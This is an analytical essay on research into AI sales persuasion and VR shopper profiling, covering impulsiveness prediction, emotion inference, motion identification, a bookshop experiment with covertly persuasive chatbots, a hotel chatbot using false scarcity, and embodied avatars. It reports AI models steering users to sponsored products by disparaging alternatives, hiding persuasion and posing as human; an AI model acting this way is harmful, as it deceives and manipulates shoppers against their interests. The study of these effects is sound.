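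A questionnaire classed 33 participants as more impulsive and 24 as less impulsive, so a program that always answered "more impulsive" would be right 58 per cent of the time. The researchers' program was right 87 per cent of the time when it used all the signals from all three tasks, and 63 to 69 per cent when it used gaze alone. In the browsing task, it reached 83 per cent using the positions of the head and hands together with what people did with the products. If that result holds up, a seller could identify more impulsive shoppers almost as accurately with a headset that has no eye cameras, such as the Meta Quest 3.

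The reported accuracy of 87 per cent is probably too high, though only a test on new shoppers could show by how much. Moghaddasi and colleagues computed 258 measures of people's behaviour and reduced them to between five and ten for the prediction. With so many measures and only 57 people, some will match the questionnaire by chance. If each measure were a coin toss, about nine of the 258 would still agree with the questionnaire, or disagree with it, for at least 37 of the 57 people. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the measures with one group of people and testing them on another. Moghaddasi and colleagues describe choosing the measures and the program's settings using data that included the people on whom they then reported its accuracy.

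The researchers also defined the "more impulsive" group only relative to the other participants, by splitting them at the median score. The group therefore includes people who scored 2.75 on a scale from one to five, which is below the midpoint. The questionnaire measured their general character rather than their impulse buying.

*Recognizing Personality Traits Using Consumer Behavior Patterns in a Virtual Retail Store* (Khatri, Marín-Morales and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same procedure on what appear to be the same 57 people. This time the program sorted them into high and low scorers on five personality traits. Its accuracy ranged from 79 per cent for extraversion and open-mindedness to 85 per cent for agreeableness.

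Agreeableness was the trait predicted best, which is odd because the questionnaire measured it worst. Answers that should have gone together often didn't, so its consistency score was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.7. Noisy scores should be harder to predict, so the result suggests that the method can find patterns in noise. Khatri and colleagues treat this trait with caution.

*Recognizing shopper demographics from behavioral responses in a virtual reality store* (Gil-López, Guixeres and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same laboratory also predicted age and gender with more than 70 per cent accuracy. It again had 57 participants, apparently the same ones. The successes in all three papers therefore seem to rest on one group of young adults in one room in Valencia. Almost none of them had used VR more than once before, so the predictions may reflect how different people cope with an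 unfamiliar headset. Customers who wear one every week might move differently.

### What a flag is worth

Even if the 87 per cent figure were right, a shop could not expect 87 per cent of the people it flags to be impulsive. In Valencia, more than half of the group counted as impulsive. Suppose instead that a shop is looking for the most impulsive 10 per cent of its customers, and that its test correctly classifies 87 per cent of them and 87 per cent of everyone else.

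Out of 1,000 customers, 100 are impulsive and the test flags 87 of them. It also wrongly flags 13 per cent of the other 900, which is 117 people. The share of flagged customers who really are impulsive is

87 / (87 + 117) ≈ 0.43.

So most of the flags are wrong. The same happened with real data in the muesli experiment, where the short model caught most of the healthy choices but 70 per cent of its flags were false.

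A seller may still profit from such a flag, because impulsive people are more than four times as common among the flagged customers as among all the shop's customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an urgent pitch ("the offer ends tonight") earns the shop an average of 20 euros more than its normal pitch from each impulsive customer, but 5 euros less from each of the others, because some of them get annoyed and leave. Using the urgent pitch on all 1,000 customers would earn the shop 2,500 euros less than the normal pitch, but using it only on flagged customers can earn it more.

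| Accuracy of the test for both groups | Customers flagged | Flagged customers who are impulsive | Change in profit if only they hear the urgent pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 204 | 43% | +1,155 euros |
| 80% | 260 | 31% | +700 euros |
| 70% | 340 | 21% | +50 euros |
| 60% | 420 | 14% | −600 euros |

The table also shows that the flag is very profitable at 87 per cent accuracy but barely profitable at 70 per cent, so it matters whether the published accuracy is inflated. The seller can find out by trying the pitch and measuring the revenue, but the 117 customers whom the shop has wrongly flagged have no way to check, because they don't know that the flag exists.

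### Why a face does not give away a feeling

The sofa avatar's software had to infer what the shopper felt to arrive at "tension up", which none of the programs described so far had to do. Inferring feelings has its own problems.

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But the way people express an emotion varies widely between cultures and situations, and even within a single situation. The same facial movement can also go with several emotions or with none, as when people scowl while concentrating.

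The software therefore misses anger in a customer who keeps a straight face and wrongly reports anger in one who is trying to read the washing instructions. These false reports can easily outnumber the correct ones, for the same reason as with the impulsive shoppers. If a customer is angry 5 per cent of the time, and scowls during 30 per cent of her angry moments and 10 per cent of the others, only about one scowl in seven comes from anger.

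A raised heart rate is hard to interpret because the heart pumps faster whenever the body needs more blood or is preparing to need it, whether the shopper is delighted by a sofa or alarmed by its price. The software has to find the reason elsewhere, and the conversation may provide it. If the shopper has just said that the price shocked her, that explains her raised heart rate, but the avatar then has little need for the heart rate data.

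A program that scores high on an emotion test may still misread what people feel, because the score depends on what the testers accept as the right answer. Often the right answer is a label that other people gave to a photograph or voice recording, or the emotion that an actor was trying to perform. The score then measures how well the program agrees with those labels. If the people who labelled the pictures mistook a squint for annoyance, a program with a perfect score would make the same mistake. A more capable AI model can consider a person's words and surroundings as well as their face, which should help, but its testers still have to find out what the person felt. They can ask, but people may not remember or may not want to say.

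A big seller could use head movements to choose a pitch without knowing what they mean. It could record head movements, pitches and sales, and let a program learn which pitch tends to work after which movement. If customers who lean back buy more often when the avatar mentions instalments, the seller doesn't have to know whether they were tense, bored or long-sighted. RETINA similarly uses eye movements to predict which laptop a shopper will choose, without any theory of what the shopper thinks.

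The short cut shares a weakness with emotion inference. A program trained on most customers can be wrong about the same minority every time, such as people with a facial palsy or people who grew up with different habits of eye contact. Taking more readings would not correct these errors, as with the earlier example of a customer whose resting face looks tense. Testing the program on students who resemble those in the training data would not reveal them.

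### How movement identifies a shopper

Head and hand movements are very good evidence of identity, though they may be poor evidence of feelings. Mark Roman Miller and colleagues recorded the movements of 511 people watching 360-degree videos in VR (*Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video*, 2020). After training on less than five minutes of movement per person, their program picked the right person out of the 511 in 95 per cent of cases.

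Vivek Nair and colleagues tested identification by movement on a far larger scale in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023). They used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Their program identified the right player 94 per cent of the time from 100 seconds of movement, and 73 per cent of the time from 10 seconds. The data reveal a player's height and reach, as well as habits such as how she swings her arms.

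These results are much stronger than the ones on personality, partly because the right answer is known for certain and partly because the samples are much larger. They don't transfer directly to a shop, because the players were all making the same kind of vigorous movement, whereas a shopper looking at a sofa may stand nearly still. The program also works only by matching a person to an earlier recording, so a shop without one can't identify her from the way she moves.

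A sales avatar could recognise a shopper on her second visit, even if she hasn't logged in. Two shops that pooled their recordings could work out that they share a customer. Each could then use the other's guesses about her impulsiveness or budget, whether or not they were right.

She can't withhold this signal, because VR doesn't work without it, but software can blur it. Nair and colleagues also built MetaGuard, a program that adds random errors to revealing measurements, such as height and arm length, before an app receives them. Larger errors protect her better but make her virtual hands less accurate, which probably matters less for choosing a sofa than for slashing at blocks in a game. The program can hide her exact measurements from the shop's app, but not from the headset maker, which needs them.

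## Experiments on AI that talks people into buying

An AI seller can change what people choose without measuring anything about their bodies. The best evidence comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). For an experiment in early 2026, the three Princeton researchers built an online bookshop and asked 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The participants expected to receive the book they picked, and didn't know that the software had randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as "sponsored".

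The software marked books as sponsored at random, so on average they suited readers as well as the others did. Readers who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, so any excess over that is the effect of the promotion.

Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine that put two unlabelled sponsored books at the top of each page of ten results. The other four had a chatbot running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2. For each search of the catalogue, the chatbot received five books, one of them sponsored. In the "placement" version, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the "persuasion" version, the researchers told it to persuade readers to choose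 sponsored books. The "labelled" version added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In the "covert" version, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers without letting them notice.

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. They also said whether they had noticed any bias, and which books they thought the shop had favoured. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again between the book and the dollar.

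| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book | Change after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Chat, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
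| Chat, covert | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference to what people chose. Telling the chatbot to sell raised the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. The effect was about the same for all five models, so it doesn't depend on one company's product.

Most readers did not notice when the chatbot steered them towards sponsored books. Only 22 per cent reported bias, but 80 per cent of the books they named as sponsored really were. When the chatbot described every book neutrally, about 11 per cent still reported bias, and most of the books they named were not sponsored, so some of the suspicion was guesswork. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the share of readers choosing sponsored books fell by about 20 percentage points, and the share who noticed bias fell to a level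 statistically indistinguishable from the neutral chatbot's.

### What the choice between a book and a dollar shows

Readers kept their books about equally often in all five versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had really convinced people, because anyone merely pushed into a choice should have been quick to take the money.

The inference seems too strong. About two-thirds of participants gave up a book they had chosen for one dollar, and nearly everyone in a pilot took the cash when offered two. Most of them apparently didn't care much which book they had picked, and people with such weak preferences are easy to steer and have little to regret afterwards. The comparison is also imprecise. Allowing for sampling error, the share of participants who kept their books could be anywhere from 5 percentage points lower to 14 points higher in the persuasion version than with the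 search engine. The figures also combine people who chose a sponsored book with people who didn't.

The sponsor may still have gained a lot. If people who chose sponsored books kept them as often as everyone else in their group, about 23 in 100 readers in the persuasion version preferred a sponsored book to a dollar, compared with 7 in 100 in the search version.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book in the persuasion version switched to cash, and five switched from cash to the book. In the search version, 10 of about 133 gave up their book. Salvi and colleagues attribute the difference to resentment at manipulation. Participants might also have reconsidered the book's value after learning that the chatbot describing it had been instructed to sell it.

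### How the chatbots sold the books

To find out what the chatbots had done, Salvi and colleagues drew up a list of eleven tactics and had three AI models check every book description for them. They counted a tactic as present only when all three models agreed. They then compared how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored and non-sponsored books.

The chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. They were also more likely to link these books to the reader's tastes (by 65 points), make flattering claims that the catalogue could not confirm (43 points) and cite the books' popularity (33 points). Outright falsehoods, such as an invented award, were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

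They also talked down books without a sponsor, adding caveats and warnings 55 percentage points more often and giving flat descriptions with no reason to read the book 42 points more often. They wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book. In an invented example, a reader who asks for a tense thriller is told that the sponsored one is impossible to put down and ideal for someone who loved the last book she mentioned, while its rival "takes a while to get going, and not everyone finishes it". Such caveats may work because they sound candid.

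These caveats and flat descriptions were the tactics most strongly associated with sponsored choices. In a statistical model covering all eleven tactics, a chatbot that attached caveats to every alternative and to no sponsored book was 21 points more likely to succeed than one that treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 points for personal links. Praise had no clear association with success, but the chatbots used it in almost every conversation, so there were very few without it for comparison.

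These results don't prove that the caveats caused the choices. The researchers randomly assigned which readers met a persuasive chatbot, but the chatbot used caveats in response to the reader. Someone who asks for "anything good for the beach" would probably have been easy to persuade anyway, and her broad request lets the chatbot find fault with four books out of five, while someone who wants a particular author is harder to persuade and gives it fewer chances to do so. Caveats would then appear more often in successful conversations even if they had no effect.

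The covert version offers some further evidence because the instruction to be subtle changed the tactics. Caveats became less one-sided, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. These and the other changes in tactics account statistically for 57 per cent of the drop in sponsored choices, but the calculation relies on the same associations. Researchers could settle the question by forbidding caveats in a random half of the conversations and comparing the results.

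### Why a "Sponsored" label did so little

Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them, and by what tactic. Most people have some when they talk to a car dealer, so they discount the dealer's praise. A "Sponsored" label should have the same effect on someone talking to a chatbot.

In the bookshop, the share of sponsored choices was 61.2 per cent without the label and warning and 55.5 per cent with both. Chance could explain the difference, and the labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4, so the label and warning may have protected some readers. But even a 15-point fall would have left the share at about twice the search engine's.

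The label identified the sponsored book but did not show how the chatbot was promoting it. Much of the promotion was in the descriptions of the other books, which had no label, so a reader could discount the praise for the labelled thriller and still believe that the other four were slow or forgettable. The chatbots used nearly the same tactics in the labelled version, but occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

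Readers may also have seen the label without connecting it to the advice, as Salvi and colleagues suggest. Only 40 per cent of people in the labelled version reported any bias, although the researchers had warned all of them. Some may not have counted an openly disclosed promotion as "bias", in which case the figure understates how much they knew. But when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by 5 percentage points, as it did among people who had seen no labels. This suggests that many people in the labelled version had not realised which books were sponsored.

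Sellers have reasons to avoid disclosure. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), earlier research found that people often miss personalised adverts in a chatbot's answers, but trust the chatbot less and find it more intrusive when it discloses them. In the bookshop experiment, labelling lowered ratings at most slightly. Readers rated their experience 4.03 out of 5 in the labelled version, compared with 4.16 in the unlabelled persuasion version and 3.85 with the search engine.

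### Training people to resist

Teaching shoppers how AI works might protect them better than labels. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game called LLMimic, in which players act as a language model in training. For about 15 minutes, they predict the next word of a text, imitate sample answers and pick the replies that a scoring system prefers. Some of the examples show how a model learns to use emotion or personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

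Each of the 274 participants then met one of three AI persuaders. Ninety-two of them had to book a hotel in Midtown Manhattan for three nights, on a budget of $200 a night. Their chatbot showed them five hotels at a time, one of them marked "Featured". It was instructed to keep recommending the featured hotel and to encourage customers to pay extra if the price was over their budget. The researchers had given the featured hotels few available rooms so that the chatbot could warn that rooms were running out.

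Of the 45 people who had watched the video, 27 (60 per cent) took a hotel that the chatbot was promoting, compared with 21 of the 47 (45 per cent) who had played the game. With groups this small, the gap could be chance. A study would need roughly 165 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The other two chatbots asked for donations to Save the Children or tried to extract money for no reason. Across all three tasks, people who had played the game had 42 per cent lower odds of giving in, a result that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Nobody spent real money. Everyone met the chatbot soon after the lesson, so the experiment can't show whether the protection would last.

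Fan and colleagues can't explain why the game made players more resistant to the hotel chatbot's advice. Players scored higher than the comparison group on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but the higher scores did not account for their resistance. They were hardly more confident that they could recognise or prevent an AI's influence. They also rated the chatbot as more persuasive and more truthful than the comparison group did, even though they followed its advice less often. Customer ratings like these would mislead a company about how much its sales chatbot influences people.

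Participants who correctly answered a one-question quiz on the most common persuasion strategies before the tasks were not significantly harder to persuade than those who got it wrong. People whose work often involved selling, negotiating or promoting ideas were easier to persuade. Each step up a seven-point scale of such experience was associated with 26 per cent higher odds of giving in. Perhaps they admire a good pitch, or people who like making deals take jobs that involve them.

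When the untrained customers explained why they had chosen a promoted hotel, only three of the 27 mentioned the AI. Most cited the price, the location or the facilities. They may have been right, because the chatbot chose which hotel to promote partly based on what the customer had asked for. No group in the experiment booked without a sales pitch, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen the same hotel anyway.

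The training could also lead people to reject good advice. Those who had played the game gave to Save the Children slightly less often, 69 per cent of the time compared with 76, although this too may be chance. Fan and colleagues accept that their game may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether honest or manipulative.

### What a profile adds

The bookshop's chatbots tailored their pitch to what readers said about their tastes. The evidence is mixed on whether a shop that also knew a customer's age, income and past orders would do better.

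The best-known result in favour comes from the GPT-4 debates that Rosenberg cites, which Salvi also led. GPT-4 received personal details about its opponents and, according to *LLM-Generated Ads*, out-argued a human rival in roughly two-thirds of trials. But it may have won because it argued better, because it knew its opponents better, or both. To separate these effects, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the personal details.

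Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which draws on 91,000 persuasive conversations about politics. In one, the model's instructions included the person's starting opinion and reasons for it. In another, they trained models on such information and nine other facts, such as age and party. In the third, they trained a separate model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person. Personalisation helped, but much less than using a larger model or training it better to persuade. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a political message nor letting people discuss it with the AI had much more effect than a single generic message.

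One explanation is that age and political party don't predict well which argument will persuade someone. Another is that a conversation makes a profile partly redundant, because a chatbot without any data can still answer the objections a customer raises. The sofa avatar, for example, can learn about the dog from the conversation instead of a purchase history.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals that were generic, correctly personalised or personalised for the wrong kind of person. The correctly personalised appeals raised more money than the generic ones in one of two studies. The wrongly personalised appeals did worse than the generic ones in both. A sales avatar that misreads a customer's face might lose sales in the same way.

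Tests with real adverts are rarer. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had AI models write adverts for a newspaper article and ran them on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. Some versions addressed men, women, young adults or people over 55, and others addressed everyone. The personalised adverts did not attract significantly more likes, shares, comments or saves, and some kinds of personalisation attracted fewer from certain groups. Meta's software chose which users within each group saw an advert, so the comparison was not fully randomised. The adverts were also tailored only by age or gender, and a large retailer knows much more than that about its customers.

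Older advertising research is more favourable to personalisation. The Advertising Research Foundation summarises a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which personalised adverts did better on average across 53 experiments that measured attitudes and intentions. There are not yet enough studies of personalisation by LLMs to pool. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only one study that had explicitly built in personalisation. No 2026 meta-analysis seems to have filled this gap.

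Shoppers may defer to an AI that has no data about them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) had an AI assistant argue against experts' recommendations on everyday decisions. The results suggest that people are more likely to follow the assistant than the expert, even when the assistant hasn't tailored its message. Yazan therefore recommends that every experiment on personalised persuasion include an assistant without personal data, since researchers could otherwise attribute to the data an effect that any chatbot would have had.

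### Attitudes are not purchases

Much of the research on AI persuasion measures opinions, but a seller needs people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition, under their own name and email address, on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. The share who signed was higher than among people who had chatted about a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

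The conversations that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, only correlations above about 0.5 and 0.7, respectively, would have been statistically significant, so the experiments could have missed a moderate link.

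The results for factual arguments are more convincing. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions, but in the second experiment it produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Similarly, a customer who already likes a sofa may need a reason to buy it today more than another fact about its springs. A study that measured only her opinion of the sofa would miss the effect of giving her that reason.

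In one version of the second experiment, the model could choose among all the strategies as the conversation went on. This produced the largest rise, 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy. Adapting to what people said therefore added at most a few points, which is a reason to doubt that adapting to bodily signals would add much. However, these are averages, and some people could respond strongly to one strategy and not at all to another.

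In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and invited them to donate some of it. The conversations raised the average donation by 8 pence. Buying something is more like donating than like signing a petition, which costs nothing, although a buyer gets something in return.

Persuasion can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of an AI that adapts to bodily signals, reviews experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and personality of a chatbot that asked for charitable gifts. The changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on what they gave. El Fraihi and colleagues found that only one kind of personalisation significantly reduced older adults' engagement on Meta, and it was the kind that older adults expected their peers to like. *Purchase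 Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that when people take shopping advice from AI, a recommendation in the chat log is no evidence of a completed transaction.

### Cheap books, typed words and one adviser

The bookshop experiment is closer to a real purchase than the political experiments are, but it still differs greatly from the sale of a sofa. Its participants spent none of their own money, and most valued their choice at less than a dollar. A customer spending 1,900 euros would probably compare prices and think it over for a few days. But she may also know less about sofa frames than about novels, and so rely more on the seller. Salvi and colleagues say the question remains open for goods such as electronics and financial products. They describe earlier consumer experiments as limited to simple choices between two options or to constrained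 laboratory settings.

The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up on the web, so the chatbot was almost their only source of information about the alternatives. Underselling the alternatives should work best under those conditions. The 61 per cent figure therefore applies to shoppers with a single adviser, whereas shoppers outside the laboratory can read reviews or ask their own AI assistant. Researchers could test the difference by giving half of the participants a second chatbot with no sponsor and counting how many of the 34 readers in 100 it wins back.

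The task took about 11 minutes. A customer who returns every month might come to trust the chatbot, or she might learn from disappointing purchases to ignore it. Opinions can also shift within one conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a claim after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a good deal early on, then moved part of the way back. If shoppers behave similarly, a seller that asks for the order at the right moment could make sales that customers would have declined ten minutes later.

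The bookshop's chatbots communicated by text, whereas a sales avatar would also have a voice and a face. Moore and colleagues also had GPT-5 argue aloud, and it changed opinions more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did, but only 24 people took part in the spoken version.

The conversation may not have mattered. Havin, Wharton Kleinman and colleagues (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found that Israelis who read AI-written paragraphs on policy questions changed their answers about as often (18.4 per cent of the time) as those who discussed the questions with an AI (19.2 per cent), though each group had only 50 people. In the bookshop, the search engine showed honest descriptions and the persuasive chatbots showed slanted ones, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the slant. No version of the shop put the slanted descriptions on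 an ordinary search page, which would have shown whether they could persuade shoppers without a conversation.

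## Experiments on giving the seller a face, a voice and a virtual space

In this research, embodiment means giving an agent, such as the bookshop's chatbot, a visible body or face, usually with a voice. To measure what embodiment adds, researchers have to compare an avatar with a text chatbot that makes much the same case. Few experiments do this, and fewer still involve shopping.

### Four talking avatars and a chatbot

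The closest experiment is *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), in which 576 Americans chose snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit on a screen. In each category, they chose between two products at the same price, one with less packaging. They made these four choices, talked to an AI about sustainable shopping for at least five minutes, and then made the choices again. Their score was the number of low-packaging products they picked, from 0 to 4.

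The most useful comparison is between two of the six groups. One talked to a "generic avatar", a picture of an unnamed woman with a synthetic voice, and the other typed to an unnamed chatbot. Both AIs had the same facts about packaging and similar instructions to hold a neutral, everyday conversation in short turns. Three more groups talked to avatars with a stronger character. These were a beluga whale who described the warming of her home, and imitations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actress Emma Watson. Participants knew that the two women had not endorsed the simulations. The sixth group had no conversation.

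| Group | Rise in score | Compared with no conversation | Compared with the chatbot | Two months later, compared with no conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | +0.49 | +0.51 | +0.66 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | +0.61 | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.29 |
| Generic avatar | 0.94 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | – | −0.05 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – | – |

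The comparisons adjust for people's starting scores and characteristics, so they differ slightly from simple subtraction. All four avatars changed people's immediate choices more than the chatbot did, and the chatbot did no better than no conversation at all. The generic avatar's lead of 0.40 over the chatbot amounts to about ten more low-packaging products per 100 choices, though with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from three to 17.

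Much of the rise was not due to the AI. People who talked to nobody also improved by 0.57, perhaps because they noticed in the second round how the two products differed.

The four avatars did not differ significantly in their immediate effects on choice, so a famous face was not necessary. Participants rated the generic avatar and the chatbot equally credible, with an average of 4.69 out of 7 for each, and almost equally attractive and trustworthy.

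Participants in this experiment chose a shampoo but neither paid for it nor received it. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also asked them how much of a bonus they would give to a climate cause, and the avatars made no detectable difference to their answers. After talking aloud about packaging for five minutes, participants could also guess which shampoo the researchers wanted them to pick. The researchers accept that this pressure may have been stronger after a spoken conversation than after a typed one.

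The chatbot was also a weak comparison because, unlike the bookshop's persuasive chatbots, it had instructions to stay neutral. The avatar's ten-point lead may not hold when both are trying to sell. It could shrink if a persuasive chatbot already wins over the people whom a face and a voice would have swayed, or grow if a face makes flattery more effective. An experiment could settle this by giving the bookshop's sales instructions to both an avatar and a chatbot.

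The voice platform's list price is eight cents a minute, so an average conversation would cost about 46 cents, not counting the language model. That is probably more than a shop earns on a bar of soap, but it would add little to the cost of selling a sofa.

### What remained after two months

About two months later, 287 of the 576 participants came back and chose products again before having another conversation. Only the whale group still scored significantly higher than the group without an AI. The difference was 0.66, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 1.10.

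The follow-up scores are not good evidence that people remember a whale better than they remember Emma Watson. The whale did not significantly outperform the average of the other three avatars, and the Thunberg group's average score was almost as high (3.13, compared with 3.24). The follow-up was also too small to detect anything but fairly large differences between avatars.

The whale group's score also changed oddly. It rose from an average of 2.86 just after the first conversation to 3.24 two months later, which fading memory can't explain, while the scores of the other avatar groups fell by 0.14 to 0.22. Participants had been able to repeat their conversation in a session in between, but a software fault left too few usable records of that session to analyse properly. The result therefore shows what happened after a series of conversations and can't show how long the effect of a single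 one lasts.

The generic avatar is more relevant to sellers. After two months, its advantage over having no conversation was 0.26, with a margin of error from −0.24 to +0.76, so the effect may have disappeared or lasted in full.

### The face or the voice

Unlike the chatbot, the generic avatar had a picture and a voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn say they can't tell which of these caused the difference in results. The pictures were static, so the voice or the act of speaking seems the more likely cause, but testing this would require groups with a voice and no picture, or a picture and no voice.

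The chatbot and the avatars also differed somewhat in what they said, which may account for some of the avatar's advantage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies. The avatars spoke through a platform from the voice company ElevenLabs, and the paper does not name the language model that supplied their words. A simple automatic classifier found questions that invite reflection in 84 per cent of the chatbot's passages and 72 per cent of the generic avatar's, and personal testimony in 2 and 10 per cent respectively.

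Another experiment that Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite found no such advantage. Future You lets people talk to an AI-generated version of their older selves, to strengthen their sense of connection with their future selves. Text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects on the main outcomes. A picture may help people less in imagining their old age than in choosing shampoo, and feeling connected to a future self is very different from buying something. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an avatar will beat text at every task.

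People can rate an AI slightly lower when it has a face as well as a voice. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, asked ten psychology practitioners to play stressed first-year students and talk to an AI, sometimes with a virtual human on the screen and sometimes by voice alone. On a scale from 0 to 10, the participants rated their trust in the voice alone at 7.5 and in the virtual human at 7.05. For how well the conversation dealt with their concerns, the scores were 8.15 and 7.2. One participant said that without a face they could imagine someone they trusted, while another liked having a friendly face to talk to. Older participants were more likely to feel pressured by the virtual human.

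With only ten participants, these gaps could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT supplied the voice and Soul Machines the virtual human, so participants may have preferred one company's product to the other's. The pressure people feel from a face is also unwelcome in a conversation about anxiety, but it might help a salesperson make a sale.

### An avatar that sells sofas

Of these experiments, the one in *Furnishing your home?* kept the words most nearly constant. Bigne, Ruiz and Curras-Perez (2024) asked 152 people in Spain to furnish a virtual living room with one of two sofas and one of two televisions. Half saw the room in a VR headset and half on a computer screen. They could press up to seven buttons for each product to learn such details as its price, delivery time and customer reviews. An avatar guided half of the participants through the purchase and read the displayed information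 aloud. The others had only the text.

The avatar made no significant difference to how much people wanted to know. They pressed 4.5 buttons per sofa with the avatar and 4.9 without it. It also didn't make them feel more absorbed, curious or in control. But they looked at the products for longer with the avatar, and wrist sensors showed higher arousal.

Both findings could have ordinary explanations. Those who had the avatar took 5 minutes 16 seconds on average, compared with 4 minutes 35 seconds for the others. Listening to a sentence usually takes longer than reading it, so people with the avatar may have looked at the sofa while they waited. Skin conductance does not distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal, so the arousal the sensors measured may have been irritation.

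Everyone in this experiment had to choose a sofa and a television, and the two sofas were almost identical, at 599 and 589 euros, so the experiment couldn't show whether the avatar would have sold more sofas. But the results do show that an avatar can hold a customer's gaze without making her any more curious about the product, so sellers should be careful with measures of engagement.

### Avatars that resemble the customer

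A shop could also make its avatar look like the person it is talking to. People tend to like others who resemble them, and are more willing to do what those people ask. The simplest way to do this is to match the customer's gender.

Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, tested such matching with an AI health coach that ran on GPT-4. Sixty people, many of them students, talked to a coach for two sessions of about five minutes. Forty wore a headset and sat opposite an avatar, whose gender matched the participant's in about half of the cases. The other 20 typed to a chatbot. The researchers instructed the coach to tell stories about itself as if it were human and never to say it was an AI. Afterwards, they offered everyone a snack as a thank-you and noted whether they took something healthy, such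 as nuts, or something sweet, such as cookies.

People taking a free snack are making a real choice, though not a purchase, and they don't know that anyone is recording it. Matching the coach's gender to the participant's did not help. The published regression figures imply that, among the 37 people in the analysis, 9 of the 19 whose coach shared their gender took a healthy snack, compared with 14 of the 18 whose coach did not. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though with so few people the difference may be chance. Matching did not make the coach more likeable either. Men looked at female coaches for longer than at male ones, and Lim and colleagues suggest that attraction may have counteracted the effect of similarity.

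In the 2024 version of the paper, people in the headset felt much more strongly that they were in the same place as the coach than people using the chatbot did (3.49 out of 5, compared with 2.58). The paper compares snack choices only between the two groups with avatars, so it gives no evidence on whether an avatar changes those choices more or less than text does. It therefore supports only the first part of Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's summary of the study, which says that embodiment increased the sense of presence but did not reliably lead to healthier snacks.

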